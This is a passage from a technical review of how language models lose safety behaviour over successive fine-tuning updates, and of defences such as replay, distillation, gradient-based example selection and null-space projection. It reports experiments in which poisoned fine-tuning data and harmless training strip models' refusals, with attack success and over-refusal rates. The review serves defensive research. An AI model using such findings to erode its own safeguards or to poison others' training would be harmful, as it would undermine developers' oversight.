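| DER | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| DER++ | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

ER almost eliminated harmful compliance in both models, but it also made them refuse far more harmless requests. On XSTest, Llama's over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. The increase barely shows on OR-Bench-hard because the original Llama model already refused most of those prompts. DER changed both models much less.

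DER++ fell between the two on most measures, and its ASR averaged 7.4% on Mistral and 1.1% on Llama over all six orders. It combines distillation with training on the stored answers. Training on the stored answers lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points alone, but by only 39.6 points when added to distillation. The distillation term apparently preserves some of the harmful compliance that the stored refusals would otherwise remove.

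These differences are unlikely to be artifacts of the procedure. Replay involves about 10% more training steps than task-only training, so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran a control with the same number of steps as replay but no replay loss. The control changed average ASR by at most 3.3 points. Repeating one order with three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a smaller test on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Gemma lost less safety under task-only training, with average ASR rising from 2.1% to 8.5%. The researchers tried ER on Gemma in only one order, where ASR ended at 1.2% and over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose from 79.0% to 91.6%.

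The proportion of harmless examples in the buffer affects both over-refusal and ASR. In two of the orders on Mistral, the researchers repeated DER++ with 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. In the first, over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, while ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the second, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, while ASR rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. The second looks like a good trade-off, but two runs can't establish the best ratio, and over-refusal was still more than three times the original model's. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) had already found that a small set of safety examples greatly improves open models, and that too many make them refuse harmless requests.

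Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried SafeLoRA, which projects finished updates onto directions associated with safety training. On Llama, it lowered average ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. They describe this as the same trade-off as with replay, but the original Llama refused 72.4% of those prompts, so SafeLoRA moved the model partway back to its original behaviour on both measures. On Mistral, the same setting gave an ASR of 72.4%, slightly worse than no protection. A stricter setting, tried in only one task order, lowered ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%. The researchers did not tune the setting for each model or measure task scores after the projection, so these results don't establish whether SafeLoRA is better or worse than replay.

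How closely a model's internal representation of refusal matched the original's did not predict how safely the model behaved.

### When the starting model is itself at fault

Distillation preserves the starting model's faults along with its good behaviour. The original Mistral complied with about half of the harmful test requests, and so did the Mistral trained with DER. The original Llama refused nearly three quarters of the hard harmless prompts, and it still did after training with DER. Choosing the buffer carefully did not prevent this. The original model had refused every harmful prompt in the buffer, but training a model to match those refusals does not train it to start refusing other harmful prompts.

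If the original model meets the safety specification, DER is probably the best of these methods, because it changes the model least. If the original model fails the specification, DER will carry the failure through every update, so the developer has to repair the model first or train on better answers than it would give. Stored answers don't fully solve the problem either. Almost a third of the buffer consisted of harmless prompts with helpful answers, yet none of the replay methods made Llama noticeably less cautious on OR-Bench-hard. Only training on the new task alone did, and it also removed much of the model's caution about harmful requests.

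*Unforgotten Safety* shows how well distillation can work with a good teacher. Its researchers first trained their models on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts, and used the result as the teacher. They then trained Llama-2-7B on a single new task:

| Method | Maths: ASR | Film reviews: ASR | Code: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
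| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

DER lowered task performance by between one and three points. Learning without Forgetting stores no old data. It compares the internal states of the old and new models on the new task's prompts and penalises differences.

### Poisoned training data

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data face a harder problem, because some of that data may be harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* simulated this by replacing 10% of the task data with dangerous requests and compliant answers. Without protection, ASR rose to between 76.7% and 86.9%. With DER, it was 2.3% after training on maths, 5.9% after film reviews and 1.7% after code. SafeInstr, the method from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, mixes safety examples into the training data much as ER does. Its ASR on the same tasks was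 5.8%, 6.4% and 7.2%, respectively.

Distillation had a lower ASR than stored answers in this experiment but a far higher one on Mistral. The most likely reason is that the teacher here was safer to copy because it had just been through safety training, while the original Mistral had an ASR of 52.1%. The experiments also differ in their data, test prompts and number of updates, so this explanation still needs a test in which only the teacher changes.

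DER also withstood heavier poisoning. On the maths task, with 30% of the data harmful, its ASR was 4.8%, against 84.8% without protection. Learning without forgetting failed, with an ASR of 55.6% when 20% of the data was harmful, probably because it has no stored refusals to counter the harmful examples. Its results with 10% harmful data are hard to interpret, because the paper gives exactly the same three ASRs for clean and poisoned data. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and one set may be a copying error.

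The buffer can be small, at least for a single update. Cutting it from 250 examples to 50 raised DER's ASR on the poisoned maths task only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Over-refusal remained a problem. Models trained with DER on poisoned data refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless prompts, averaged over three prompt sets, compared with about 1% for unprotected models. Without the teacher's own rate, it is unclear how much of this over-refusal came from the teacher rather than from DER.

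### Choosing which examples to train on

A developer can also choose the replayed examples for their effect on the model. Kaczér and colleagues did this to prevent emergent misalignment. They scored each candidate example by

s = (error of misaligned models − error of the aligned model) ÷ (error of the aligned model + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps very low errors from dominating the ranking. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer much less likely than the aligned model does, so training on it should push against misalignment. The misaligned models came from other datasets than the one under test, since a developer wouldn't know in advance what a customer will upload.

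Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which the researchers removed because they made the trained models' answers to general questions less coherent. Adding top-scoring harmless examples from the remainder, equal to 5% of the training data, cut Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 18.8% to 1.0%. Randomly chosen examples cut it to 2.2%. Neither set weakened the narrow behaviour. However, these tests did not measure refusals, and a buffer without refusals may do little to preserve them, so the choice of examples depends on which behaviour the developer wants to protect.

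Selection can also apply to the new task data, with no stored examples at all. Because large-gradient examples do the most damage to safety, the algorithm in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* leaves them out, one batch at a time:

1. Compute the model's error on each example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average.
2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
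3. Train only on those closest to the median size, keeping a fifth of the original batch.

The researchers trained three models on general instructions, then school maths, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. The figures below are attack success rates (ASRs) on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, averaged over the stages of training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
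|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty, all examples | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Training on less data explains only a small part of the improvement, since random selection helped much less. Limiting the size of each gradient instead of dropping examples also did little, with a best result of 31.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients was safest but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with choosing those with gradients near the median. In two other task orders on Llama, choosing examples near the median reduced ASR to about 1%.

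The rule also helped preserve the models' performance on earlier tasks. After all four stages, Qwen3-4B solved 61.8% of the maths problems with the rule and 40.4% with ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training, the rule raised average task performance on both Qwen models and left it practically unchanged on Llama.

Selection nonetheless slows the loss of safety rather than preventing it. Before training, ASR was 2.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, well below the averages after training with the median rule. The researchers didn't report over-refusal, so their results may leave out some of the method's drawbacks. The method also takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training.

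The rule also tends to discard examples with short answers. Answers in the large-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 54.6 near the median. This does little harm when the developer wants general skill in a field, but if the update is meant to teach the model to give short labels, the rule will tend to discard the examples that teach this.

### Longer series

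Good results after one or three updates don't guarantee good results after many. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, and tracked a safety score that averages the refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from bias. One of its comparison methods mixed 10% safety data into every stage. With this method, the score fell from 91.4 to 82.5 after the first stage, then to 73.8, 64.8, 57.2 and finally 50.9. Without the safety data, it ended at 24.9. EWC did worse than mixing, scoring 52.1 after three stages against 64.8.

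This steady decline looks very different from the result of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, where ER made the models refuse too much. The difference may come partly from what was measured, because refusal examples don't necessarily protect truthfulness or prevent bias. The safety data also came from a different collection. Still, a developer can't assume that a fixed share of safety examples will keep a model's behaviour stable.

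Guo, Wu and Yiu's own method therefore measures safety after each training stage. It tests the model on 200 harmful prompts, and if the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original model's, it runs 200 extra training steps on a mixture of safety and task data. Because the comparison is always with the original model, small losses can't accumulate unnoticed. The method also restricts the directions in which the weights can move, and adding the check to those restrictions raised the final safety score by 1.5 points.

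The buffer can run out of room. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking tasks, with 500,000 steps for each. One algorithm, SAC, learned from a buffer of the latest million steps. It kept its skill at an earlier task only until new steps displaced too many of that task's samples. Filling the buffer with an even sample of the whole history avoids this sudden loss, but each task's share of the buffer still shrinks as tasks accumulate.

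Safety examples could face the same problem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same 500 examples at every stage, which works as long as the list of behaviours to protect stays the same. In a real series of updates, each repaired fault adds to that list, so the buffer must either grow or hold fewer examples of each behaviour. None of these language-model experiments added examples of newly repaired faults to the buffer between updates.

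In reinforcement learning, a model can also forget within a single training run, because its changing behaviour determines what data it sees next. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by collecting a language model's successful attempts at reasoning tasks and using them for ordinary supervised training. Training on the attempts in their original order caused substantially more forgetting than training on them in shuffled order. Replaying successful attempts during reinforcement learning reduced the forgetting, and final accuracy was as good or better. The experiments concern reasoning rather than safety, but they suggest that a long training run needs replay throughout, not only when the task changes.

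The language models in these experiments are small. Kaczér and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the others used models with 2 to 9 billion. Guo, Wu and Yiu cite evidence that larger models revert more readily to their behaviour before safety training, so larger models might be harder to keep safe with replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested only fixed harmful requests, so their results don't show whether the refusals that replay preserves would withstand an attacker who adapts to them. The longest series had five updates, about as many as Cursor releases in a day at its fastest pace.

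## Restricting the directions in which weights can move

A developer can restrict how the weights move by removing the part of each training step that would disturb protected behaviour. Replay, by contrast, influences an update only through the examples it adds and does not limit the directions in which the weights can move.

Take the toy spam filter again, with only two words. It scores an email by counting "invoice" and "payment" and multiplying each count by its weight. A fraudulent bill with counts (2, 1) should score higher, while an honest bill with counts (3, 4) should keep its score. Ordinary training moves the weights by u = (2, 1). This raises the fraudulent bill's score by 5 and the honest bill's by 10. Only movement along k = (3, 4) changes the honest bill's score, so projection subtracts that part of u:

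u' = u − k (k·u)/(k·k) = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6).

The honest bill's score now stays the same, since 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, but protecting it slows learning, because the fraudulent bill's score rises by 1 instead of 5. If the developer also had to protect a second honest email with a different mix of the two words, the filter could not learn anything. Language models have far more directions in which their weights can move, but each protected behaviour still rules out some of them.

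### The calculation for one layer

Most of a language model's weights belong to layers that multiply an input vector by a matrix W. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out the calculation for one such layer:

1. Run the original model on the text to be protected and record the layer's input vectors. They form the columns of a matrix K, with d rows (the width of the layer) and one column per token.
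2. An update Δ leaves the layer's outputs on this text unchanged if (W + Δ)K = WK, which means ΔK = 0.
3. K has too many columns to handle easily, so compute KKᵀ, which is only d by d. A vector v with KKᵀv = 0 also satisfies Kᵀv = 0, because vᵀKKᵀv is the squared length of Kᵀv. The directions that the protected inputs never use are therefore the null space of KKᵀ.
4. Find those directions by singular value decomposition, KKᵀ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are directions, and the eigenvalues in Λ measure how much the protected inputs use each one. Collect the columns with eigenvalue zero in a matrix Û and form P = ÛÛᵀ.
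5. At each training step, replace the gradient G by GP. Since PK = 0, the new weights satisfy (W − ηGP)K = WK, where η is the step size.

A small enough projected step never increases the training error, because GP cannot point against G. The protection also carries through the network, because if the first layer's outputs on the protected text don't change, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and the same holds for later layers. With exact projection in every trained layer, the model would process the protected text identically however long training lasted. This guarantee doesn't extend to other text, even a rewording of the same request.

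In practice the projection is rarely exact. A set of 520 prompts of ten tokens each supplies 5,200 input vectors, which can be enough to span every direction in a layer of width 4,096 and leave no null space. Niu and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues below 0.0005 as zero. A higher cut-off leaves more room for learning but protects less. AlphaEdit, a method for editing single facts, uses the same calculation.

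### Protecting safety while the model learns a task

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses harmful prompts as the protected text. Its method, GuardSpace, computes P once from 520 such prompts and builds it into the low-rank adapter, so the layer's weights become W' + BAP. The adapter then has almost no effect on the recorded inputs, whatever values training gives to A and B.

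GuardSpace also splits each weight matrix into components, ranks them by how much they contribute to the layer's outputs on harmful prompts, and freezes the most important ones. It initializes the adapter from the 128 least important components instead of from zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on film reviews, news topics and school maths, with harmful examples mixed into the data. The table gives averages over the three tasks. SafeInstr is the replay method described earlier, and AsFT penalises weight movement in directions associated with harmful behaviour.

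| Method | Unsafe replies | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 35.8% |
| Ordinary adapter | 40.5% | 67.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 17.6% | 64.7% |
| SafeInstr | 14.5% | 65.7% |
| AsFT | 8.1% | 67.9% |
| GuardSpace | 2.4% | 69.8% |

On the maths task, the share of unsafe replies stayed between 1.2% and 3.6% as the researchers raised the proportion of harmful training data from zero to 20%. The projector accounts for most of this protection. Removing it raised the share of unsafe replies from 3.6% to 52.0%, while starting the adapter from zero raised it only to 5.2%. When the projector was built from 120 prompts, 24.8% of replies were unsafe, compared with 4% to 6% when it was built from more than 220.

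GuardSpace does not protect abilities that the harmful prompts don't exercise. Gemma-2-9B solved 77.2% of the problems before maths training and 70.2% after training with GuardSpace. After training with SafeInstr instead, it solved 76.2%, with the same share of unsafe replies. These experiments measured only unsafe replies and task accuracy, which would not reveal a rise in over-refusal.

SafeLoRA needs no prompts at all. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two published versions of a model, such as Llama-2 before and after its chat training, and subtract one set of weights from the other:

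V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

The method trains an adapter in the usual way and then projects the finished update onto the directions in V, but only in layers where projection would change the update by more than a set threshold. These were about 11% of layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

GuardSpace and SafeLoRA rest on opposite assumptions. GuardSpace removes the parts of an update that would affect how the model processes harmful prompts, whereas SafeLoRA keeps only the parts that lie in the directions where alignment changed the model. Those directions also reflect everything else the model learned in chat training, such as following instructions, so any one of them may have nothing to do with safety.

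The exact projection matrix in SafeLoRA is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V is square and has full rank, this equals the identity matrix and leaves every update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues recommend a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. This formula rescales each direction by how much alignment changed it, so it isn't strictly a projection, and it can shrink the whole update when V is small.

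The faster formula still worked better in the paper's tests. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 scored 1.06 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.18 with the exact formula, and it also gave better answers to ordinary questions. The exact formula evidently did change the updates, perhaps because V lacked full rank or because of rounding errors. SafeLoRA's benefit may therefore come partly from weakening the adapter, which would fit its uneven results in the replay comparison.

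### Protecting general ability while the model learns safety

The same algebra can protect general ability from safety training. Niu and colleagues' method, NSPO, takes its protected inputs from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code. It trains the model on safety by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, a safety classifier scores them, and training favours those that score above the average. NSPO computes the projection once and applies it to every gradient.

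NSPO drops the KL penalty usual in this kind of training, because the penalty also pulls the model back towards its old unsafe answers. In a comparison without projection, training with the penalty preserved general ability but weakened safety, and training without it did the reverse. NSPO avoided most of both losses.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SafeRLHF, W-DOOR and BFPO are other safety-training methods, and SORRY-Bench is another set of harmful requests.

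| Training | HarmBench: ASR | SORRY-Bench: ASR | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 32.3% | 38.0% | 75.3% | 44.6% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 37.2% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NSPO cut the HarmBench attack success rate from 7.5% to 0.2%. The clearest decline was in following instructions, where the model's win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. Increasing the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 improved general ability but reduced safety, because protecting more text left less room for learning. W-DOOR made the model about as safe as NSPO did but halved its score on competition maths.

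Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect far less and update the protection more often. Their method, OGPSA, takes small sets of examples for the abilities to be preserved, typically one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with 200 examples each. It computes the gradient of the model's error on each set. For a small update u, the error on a reference set changes by approximately

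change in error ≈ g_ref · u,

so OGPSA removes from every safety gradient the part that lies along the reference gradients. With two reference sets, it protects only two directions among billions. NSPO protects a layer's whole output on the stored text, while OGPSA protects only the average error on each set, and only for small steps. It therefore recomputes the reference gradients every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training.

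Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA on Qwen2.5-7B with supervised safety training followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The share of instructions the model followed correctly fell from 64.3% to 51.9% without projection, but only to 64.0% with it. Safety results were similar either way. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, was slightly worse with projection (70.6%) than without it (72.1%).

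The headline figure, an average gain over ten benchmarks, makes projection's advantage look broader than it was. Projection increased this gain from 34.0% to 42.7%, but the average uses relative changes, so benchmarks with low starting scores count heavily. About 7.5 points of this increase come from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The original model scored 3.3% on it, and safety training lowered the score to 0.5% without projection and 3.0% with it.

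### Protecting safety over several domains

GuardSpace, NSPO and OGPSA protect a model during one round of training, or two in OGPSA's case. SafeAnchor, the method Guo, Wu and Yiu tested on up to five domains in turn, combines projection with the safety check and repair training described earlier. It works as follows:

1. Collect 500 examples, including harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. Use them to estimate the Fisher information matrix F for each layer's adapter weights.
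2. Keep the leading eigenvectors of F, enough to account for 90% of the measured sensitivity. About eight directions per layer were sufficient.
3. While training on the new domain, remove the part of each gradient that lies in these directions. In layers where F is small, remove only some of it.
4. Add a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on the 500 examples close to those of the previous version.
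5. After each domain, run the safety check and, if necessary, the repair training.
6. Recompute the sensitive directions on the new model and merge them with the old ones, dropping the weakest so that the set doesn't grow.

The table compares Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety scores with those of other methods in the same experiment. SafeGrad, an earlier method, removes the parts of each task gradient that conflict with safety.

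| Training | Start | After 1 domain | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters | 91.4 | 78.3 | 43.6 | 24.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 64.8 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor performed slightly worse on tasks than ordinary adapters, averaging 61.4 over the first three domains against 62.7. Its final safety score varied by only 1.3 points across the six possible orders of those domains. After training on three domains, the model refused 78.4% of harmful requests with an automatically optimised jailbreak attached, compared with 31.2% for ordinary adapters.

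Projection contributed most of the safety gain. Full projection alone raised the safety score after three domains from 43.6 to 79.6, but lowered task performance by 4.4 points. Relaxing the projection in less sensitive layers recovered more than half of that loss and raised the safety score to 82.4. The KL penalty added 1.3 points, and the safety check accounted for the rest of the gain.

Even so, SafeAnchor loses about two points per domain, and the loss had not levelled off after five domains. At that rate, it would lose about 39 points over 20 updates. This may be partly because the KL penalty compares each version only with the previous one, and small drops don't trigger the safety check.

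### The objection from curvature

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that projection gives false reassurance. Safety depends on relatively few of the directions in which a model's billions of weights can move, so a random update would almost certainly miss them, yet training on harmless data still damages safety. They argue that this happens because training can start in a harmless direction and then curve into a sensitive one.

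A model with two weights shows how. Let a affect the task and s affect safety, with both starting at zero, and let the task error be −a − c·a·s. Training initially pushes only on a, because the push on s is c·a, which is zero. As a grows, the push on s grows with it. If a increases at a steady rate, so that a = t after training time t, then s increases at the rate ct and reaches

s ≈ ct²/2.

Near a well-aligned starting point, the loss of safety is roughly quadratic in the displacement. With sensitivity λ it is ½λs², or

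safety loss ≈ λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss by 16. A model could look stable in an early test and fail soon afterwards.

In the general case, the displacement after time t is

θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + …,

where g is the task gradient at the start and H is the matrix of its derivatives. The quartic law needs three conditions, which Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition. Safety must depend mainly on a few highly sensitive directions. The initial gradient g must have almost no component in them. The curvature term Hg must have a substantial one. The law also assumes smooth functions, very small training steps, a short training time and a model that starts out optimally aligned, although an appendix relaxes the last assumption.

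The published proof has a gap because its estimate of the safety loss allows an error proportional to t³. For small t, this error could be large enough to cancel the loss that the theorem predicts, which is proportional to t⁴. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. The gap may be repairable. KL divergence can't be negative, so the t³ term must be zero if the initial direction has exactly no effect on safety. The t⁴ rate could then be right, but the remaining terms might make the loss smaller than the formula suggests.

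The experiments support parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. They measured sensitivity on 100 safe answers and confirmed that a few directions account for most of it. They then computed an overlap score, approximately uᵀFu, for each finished update u. When they trained all the weights, the score generally separated harmful datasets from benign ones, but it failed on 100 Alpaca examples chosen because they damage safety. When the researchers trained adapters, the score showed no clear relation to harm.

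They did not measure how safety loss grows with training time, estimate the curvature term or test a projection method. Not every harmless dataset caused damage. Training Llama with an adapter on either maths or dialogue summaries barely changed its harmfulness score (1.11 before, 1.10 after), but the same maths training raised Qwen's from 1.24 to 3.63. The theory explains how harmless training can damage safety, but these results don't show that such damage is inevitable.

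### How far the objection reaches

The theorem describes ordinary training that happens to start in a harmless direction. Springer and colleagues cite GuardSpace as a defence that ensures such a start, but GuardSpace restricts the update throughout training. In the two-weight model, projecting every step removes any change to s, so s stays at zero and the quartic loss disappears. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because if no step has a component in a fixed set of directions, the total update has none either.

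A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions change as the weights move. Suppose the safety loss is ½λ(s + b·a²)². At the start, s is the only sensitive direction. If projection holds s at zero while a grows to t, the loss becomes ½λb²t⁴, which is again quartic. Recomputing the sensitive direction at every step would let s fall as a grew, keeping s + b·a² near zero. Springer and colleagues accept that continually updated projections could avoid the problem. They also have a version of their theorem for rotating sensitive directions, but it requires the curvature effect to be stronger than the rotation effect, and they measured neither.

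The risk of going out of date depends on what a method protects. GuardSpace and NSPO keep layer outputs on stored text unchanged. This protection doesn't rely on a local approximation, so curvature does not undermine it for the stored text, apart from leaks due to the eigenvalue cut-off. GuardSpace's attack success rate stayed near its minimum for eight passes through the training data, but rose above 20% after six or seven when the projector was removed. Prompts unlike the stored ones are a greater weakness for these methods than curvature.

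OGPSA and SafeAnchor rely on gradients, which describe the model only near its current weights. Both papers found that recomputing them helps. Sun and colleagues varied how often OGPSA did so while training Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of answers:

| Reference gradients | Resistance to harmful requests | Obscure facts | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6% | 1.6% | 63.2% |
| Never recomputed | 65.1% | 1.5% | 60.8% |
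| Every 10 steps | 65.0% | 2.9% | 61.9% |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6% | 3.4% | 63.4% |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6% | 3.5% | 59.9% |

Reference gradients from the start of training did nothing to protect factual knowledge on this test. Recomputing them every two steps gave the best results for safety and factual knowledge but the worst for following instructions. Never recomputing them gave the highest MMLU score.

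SafeAnchor's sensitive directions changed more slowly. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to zero for unrelated ones, was between 0.87 and 0.91 from one domain to the next and 0.82 from start to finish. Even this moderate change mattered, because the safety score after three domains was 85.2 with the directions recomputed and 80.1 without. The late-layer rise in sensitivity that Guo and colleagues reported in *When Safety Routing Breaks* is another reason to recompute.

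The optimiser can also weaken the protection a projection gives, because the guarantees assume that the weights move exactly along the projected gradient. Common optimisers such as AdamW, which Guo, Wu and Yiu used, rescale each number in the gradient separately, and this can reintroduce movement in a protected direction. GuardSpace avoids this by building the projector into the adapter, and other methods could do so by projecting the optimiser's final step.

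| Method | Computes protected directions | Applies projection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardSpace | Once, before training | Throughout training | 520 harmful prompts for the projector |
| SafeLoRA | Once, from two sets of weights | Once, after training | 0.009 seconds to build a projection matrix |
| NSPO | Once, before training | Every step | 85 seconds per step on Llama, against 81 without projection |
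| OGPSA | Every 5 or 30 steps | Every step | 2 h 56 min of supervised training, against 1 h 49 min |
| SafeAnchor | After every domain | Every step | About 1.3 times ordinary training time |

Recomputing at these rates takes a manageable amount of time. SafeAnchor needs about 12 minutes per domain, out of two and a half hours, to recompute its directions. OGPSA adds about 60% to supervised training time but is still faster than mixing in general data, which took 4 hours 5 minutes. NSPO was faster than the same training with a KL penalty, which took 108 seconds per step.

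Over many updates, the list of protected behaviours may become a bigger problem than computing time. SafeAnchor protects about eight directions among the 131,072 adapter weights it uses for one matrix, which leaves nearly all directions free. But it keeps the number near eight by discarding the weakest directions after each merge, and it could discard one that protects an old repair. Methods based on stored text can keep every old example, but their null space shrinks as the collection grows. Projecting the weights back into a region proved safe would avoid relying on samples of behaviour, provided the developer can find such a region.

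## Editing one fact or behaviour at a time

Model editing is the narrowest kind of weight update. The developer specifies one prompt and the answer the model should give, such as the name of a company's new chief executive, then calculates a change to a few weight matrices that produces this answer. Many methods are locate-then-edit, meaning they find the layers that retrieve a fact and then change only those layers. Two early examples still used as baselines are ROME, which edits one fact at a time, and MEMIT, which can edit many together.

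### A layer as a key-value store

Each block of a language model contains a feed-forward network, whose last matrix W turns an input vector k into an output Wk. Editing methods treat k as a key and the output as the value stored under it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States is", where the key is the vector that reaches W at "States", the last word of the subject. The editing method first uses gradient descent to search for a value v that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes W so that k produces v while other keys keep their old values.

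Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to preserve, and let r = v − W₀k be the gap between the desired output and the present one. The editor chooses the change Δ that minimises

λ₁‖Δk − r‖² + λ₂‖ΔK₀‖².

The first term is small when the edit works, and the second is small when old keys still produce their old values. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ₁(Δk − r)kᵀ + λ₂ΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, and therefore

Δ = λ₁ r kᵀ (λ₁ kkᵀ + λ₂ K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

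The matrix K₀K₀ᵀ comes from running the model once on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia. As λ₁ approaches infinity, the edit must fit the new fact exactly, as in ROME. As λ₂ approaches infinity, the edit must stay within the null space of the old keys, as in AlphaEdit.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where W₀ is the identity matrix and every key is therefore its own value. The old keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The edit should make the key (1, 1) produce (1, 1.9), so r = (0, 0.9). With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, and a semicolon between the rows of a matrix,

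kkᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ = (5, 1; 1, 2)

kᵀ(kkᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹ = (1/9, 4/9)

Δ = (0, 0; 0.1, 0.4).

The new key now produces (1, 1.5), a little over halfway to the target. The old keys produce (2, 0.2) and (0, 1.4), so the edit has disturbed both. Raising λ₁ to 10 moves the new key's output to (1, 1.83), but it also moves the old keys' outputs to (2, 0.33) and (0, 1.67). The edit changes the second input's weight four times as much as the first's because the old keys use the second input less.

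Real layers have much more room for separate keys, since each key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.04 between the keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B, so an edit to one subject barely affects another.

### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers judge an edit by three scores. For example, an edit might correct the answer to "Where was the last Summer Olympics held?" (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025, *MEMOIR*). Reliability measures whether the model gives the new answer to that question. Generality measures whether it also gives that answer when the question is reworded, as in "Which city held the last Summer Olympics?" Locality measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Some papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity".

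Generality is hardest to achieve when a developer edits several facts about one subject, because the facts share a key and a single value has to produce all the new answers. Liu, Si and colleagues found that edited models could recall the facts in the wording used for the edit but often failed when a user asked for them in a question or an instruction. Rewording hardly changed the key (similarity 0.88 to 0.92), but the inverse matrix in the formula amplifies changes in directions that old keys seldom use, as in the small example above. Rewording moved the layer's output by 26.1 units on average, while the edited answer withstood random disturbances of only about 23.3 units, compared with 92.9 for a single edited fact. Comparing the movement with the tolerance is rough, because rewording doesn't move the output in a random direction.

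An edit can look local if a test checks only the model's top answer, because the test misses changes in the probabilities behind that answer. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on removing memorised text, therefore uses KL divergence to measure how much an edit changes the next-word distribution on random passages. It also checks whether the edit disrupts other passages that need the same words. Without such a check, an edit that suppresses a dangerous phrase could pass its tests while making the model worse at harmless sentences that contain the phrase.

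### Why long series of edits fail

Small overlaps between keys add up. If two subjects' keys have a similarity of 0.04 and there is no further protection, an edit to one subject changes the output for the other's key by roughly 4% of the intended change. Over 10,000 edits, such changes would add up to about four times the size of one edit if their directions were random, and to 400 times if they all pointed the same way. The weights also tend to grow as edits accumulate.

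Liu, Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of editor. In the table, A_t = K₀K₀ᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + k_tk_tᵀ, which includes the keys of all edits so far.

| Editor | Change made by edit t | Upper bound on growth of the weights |
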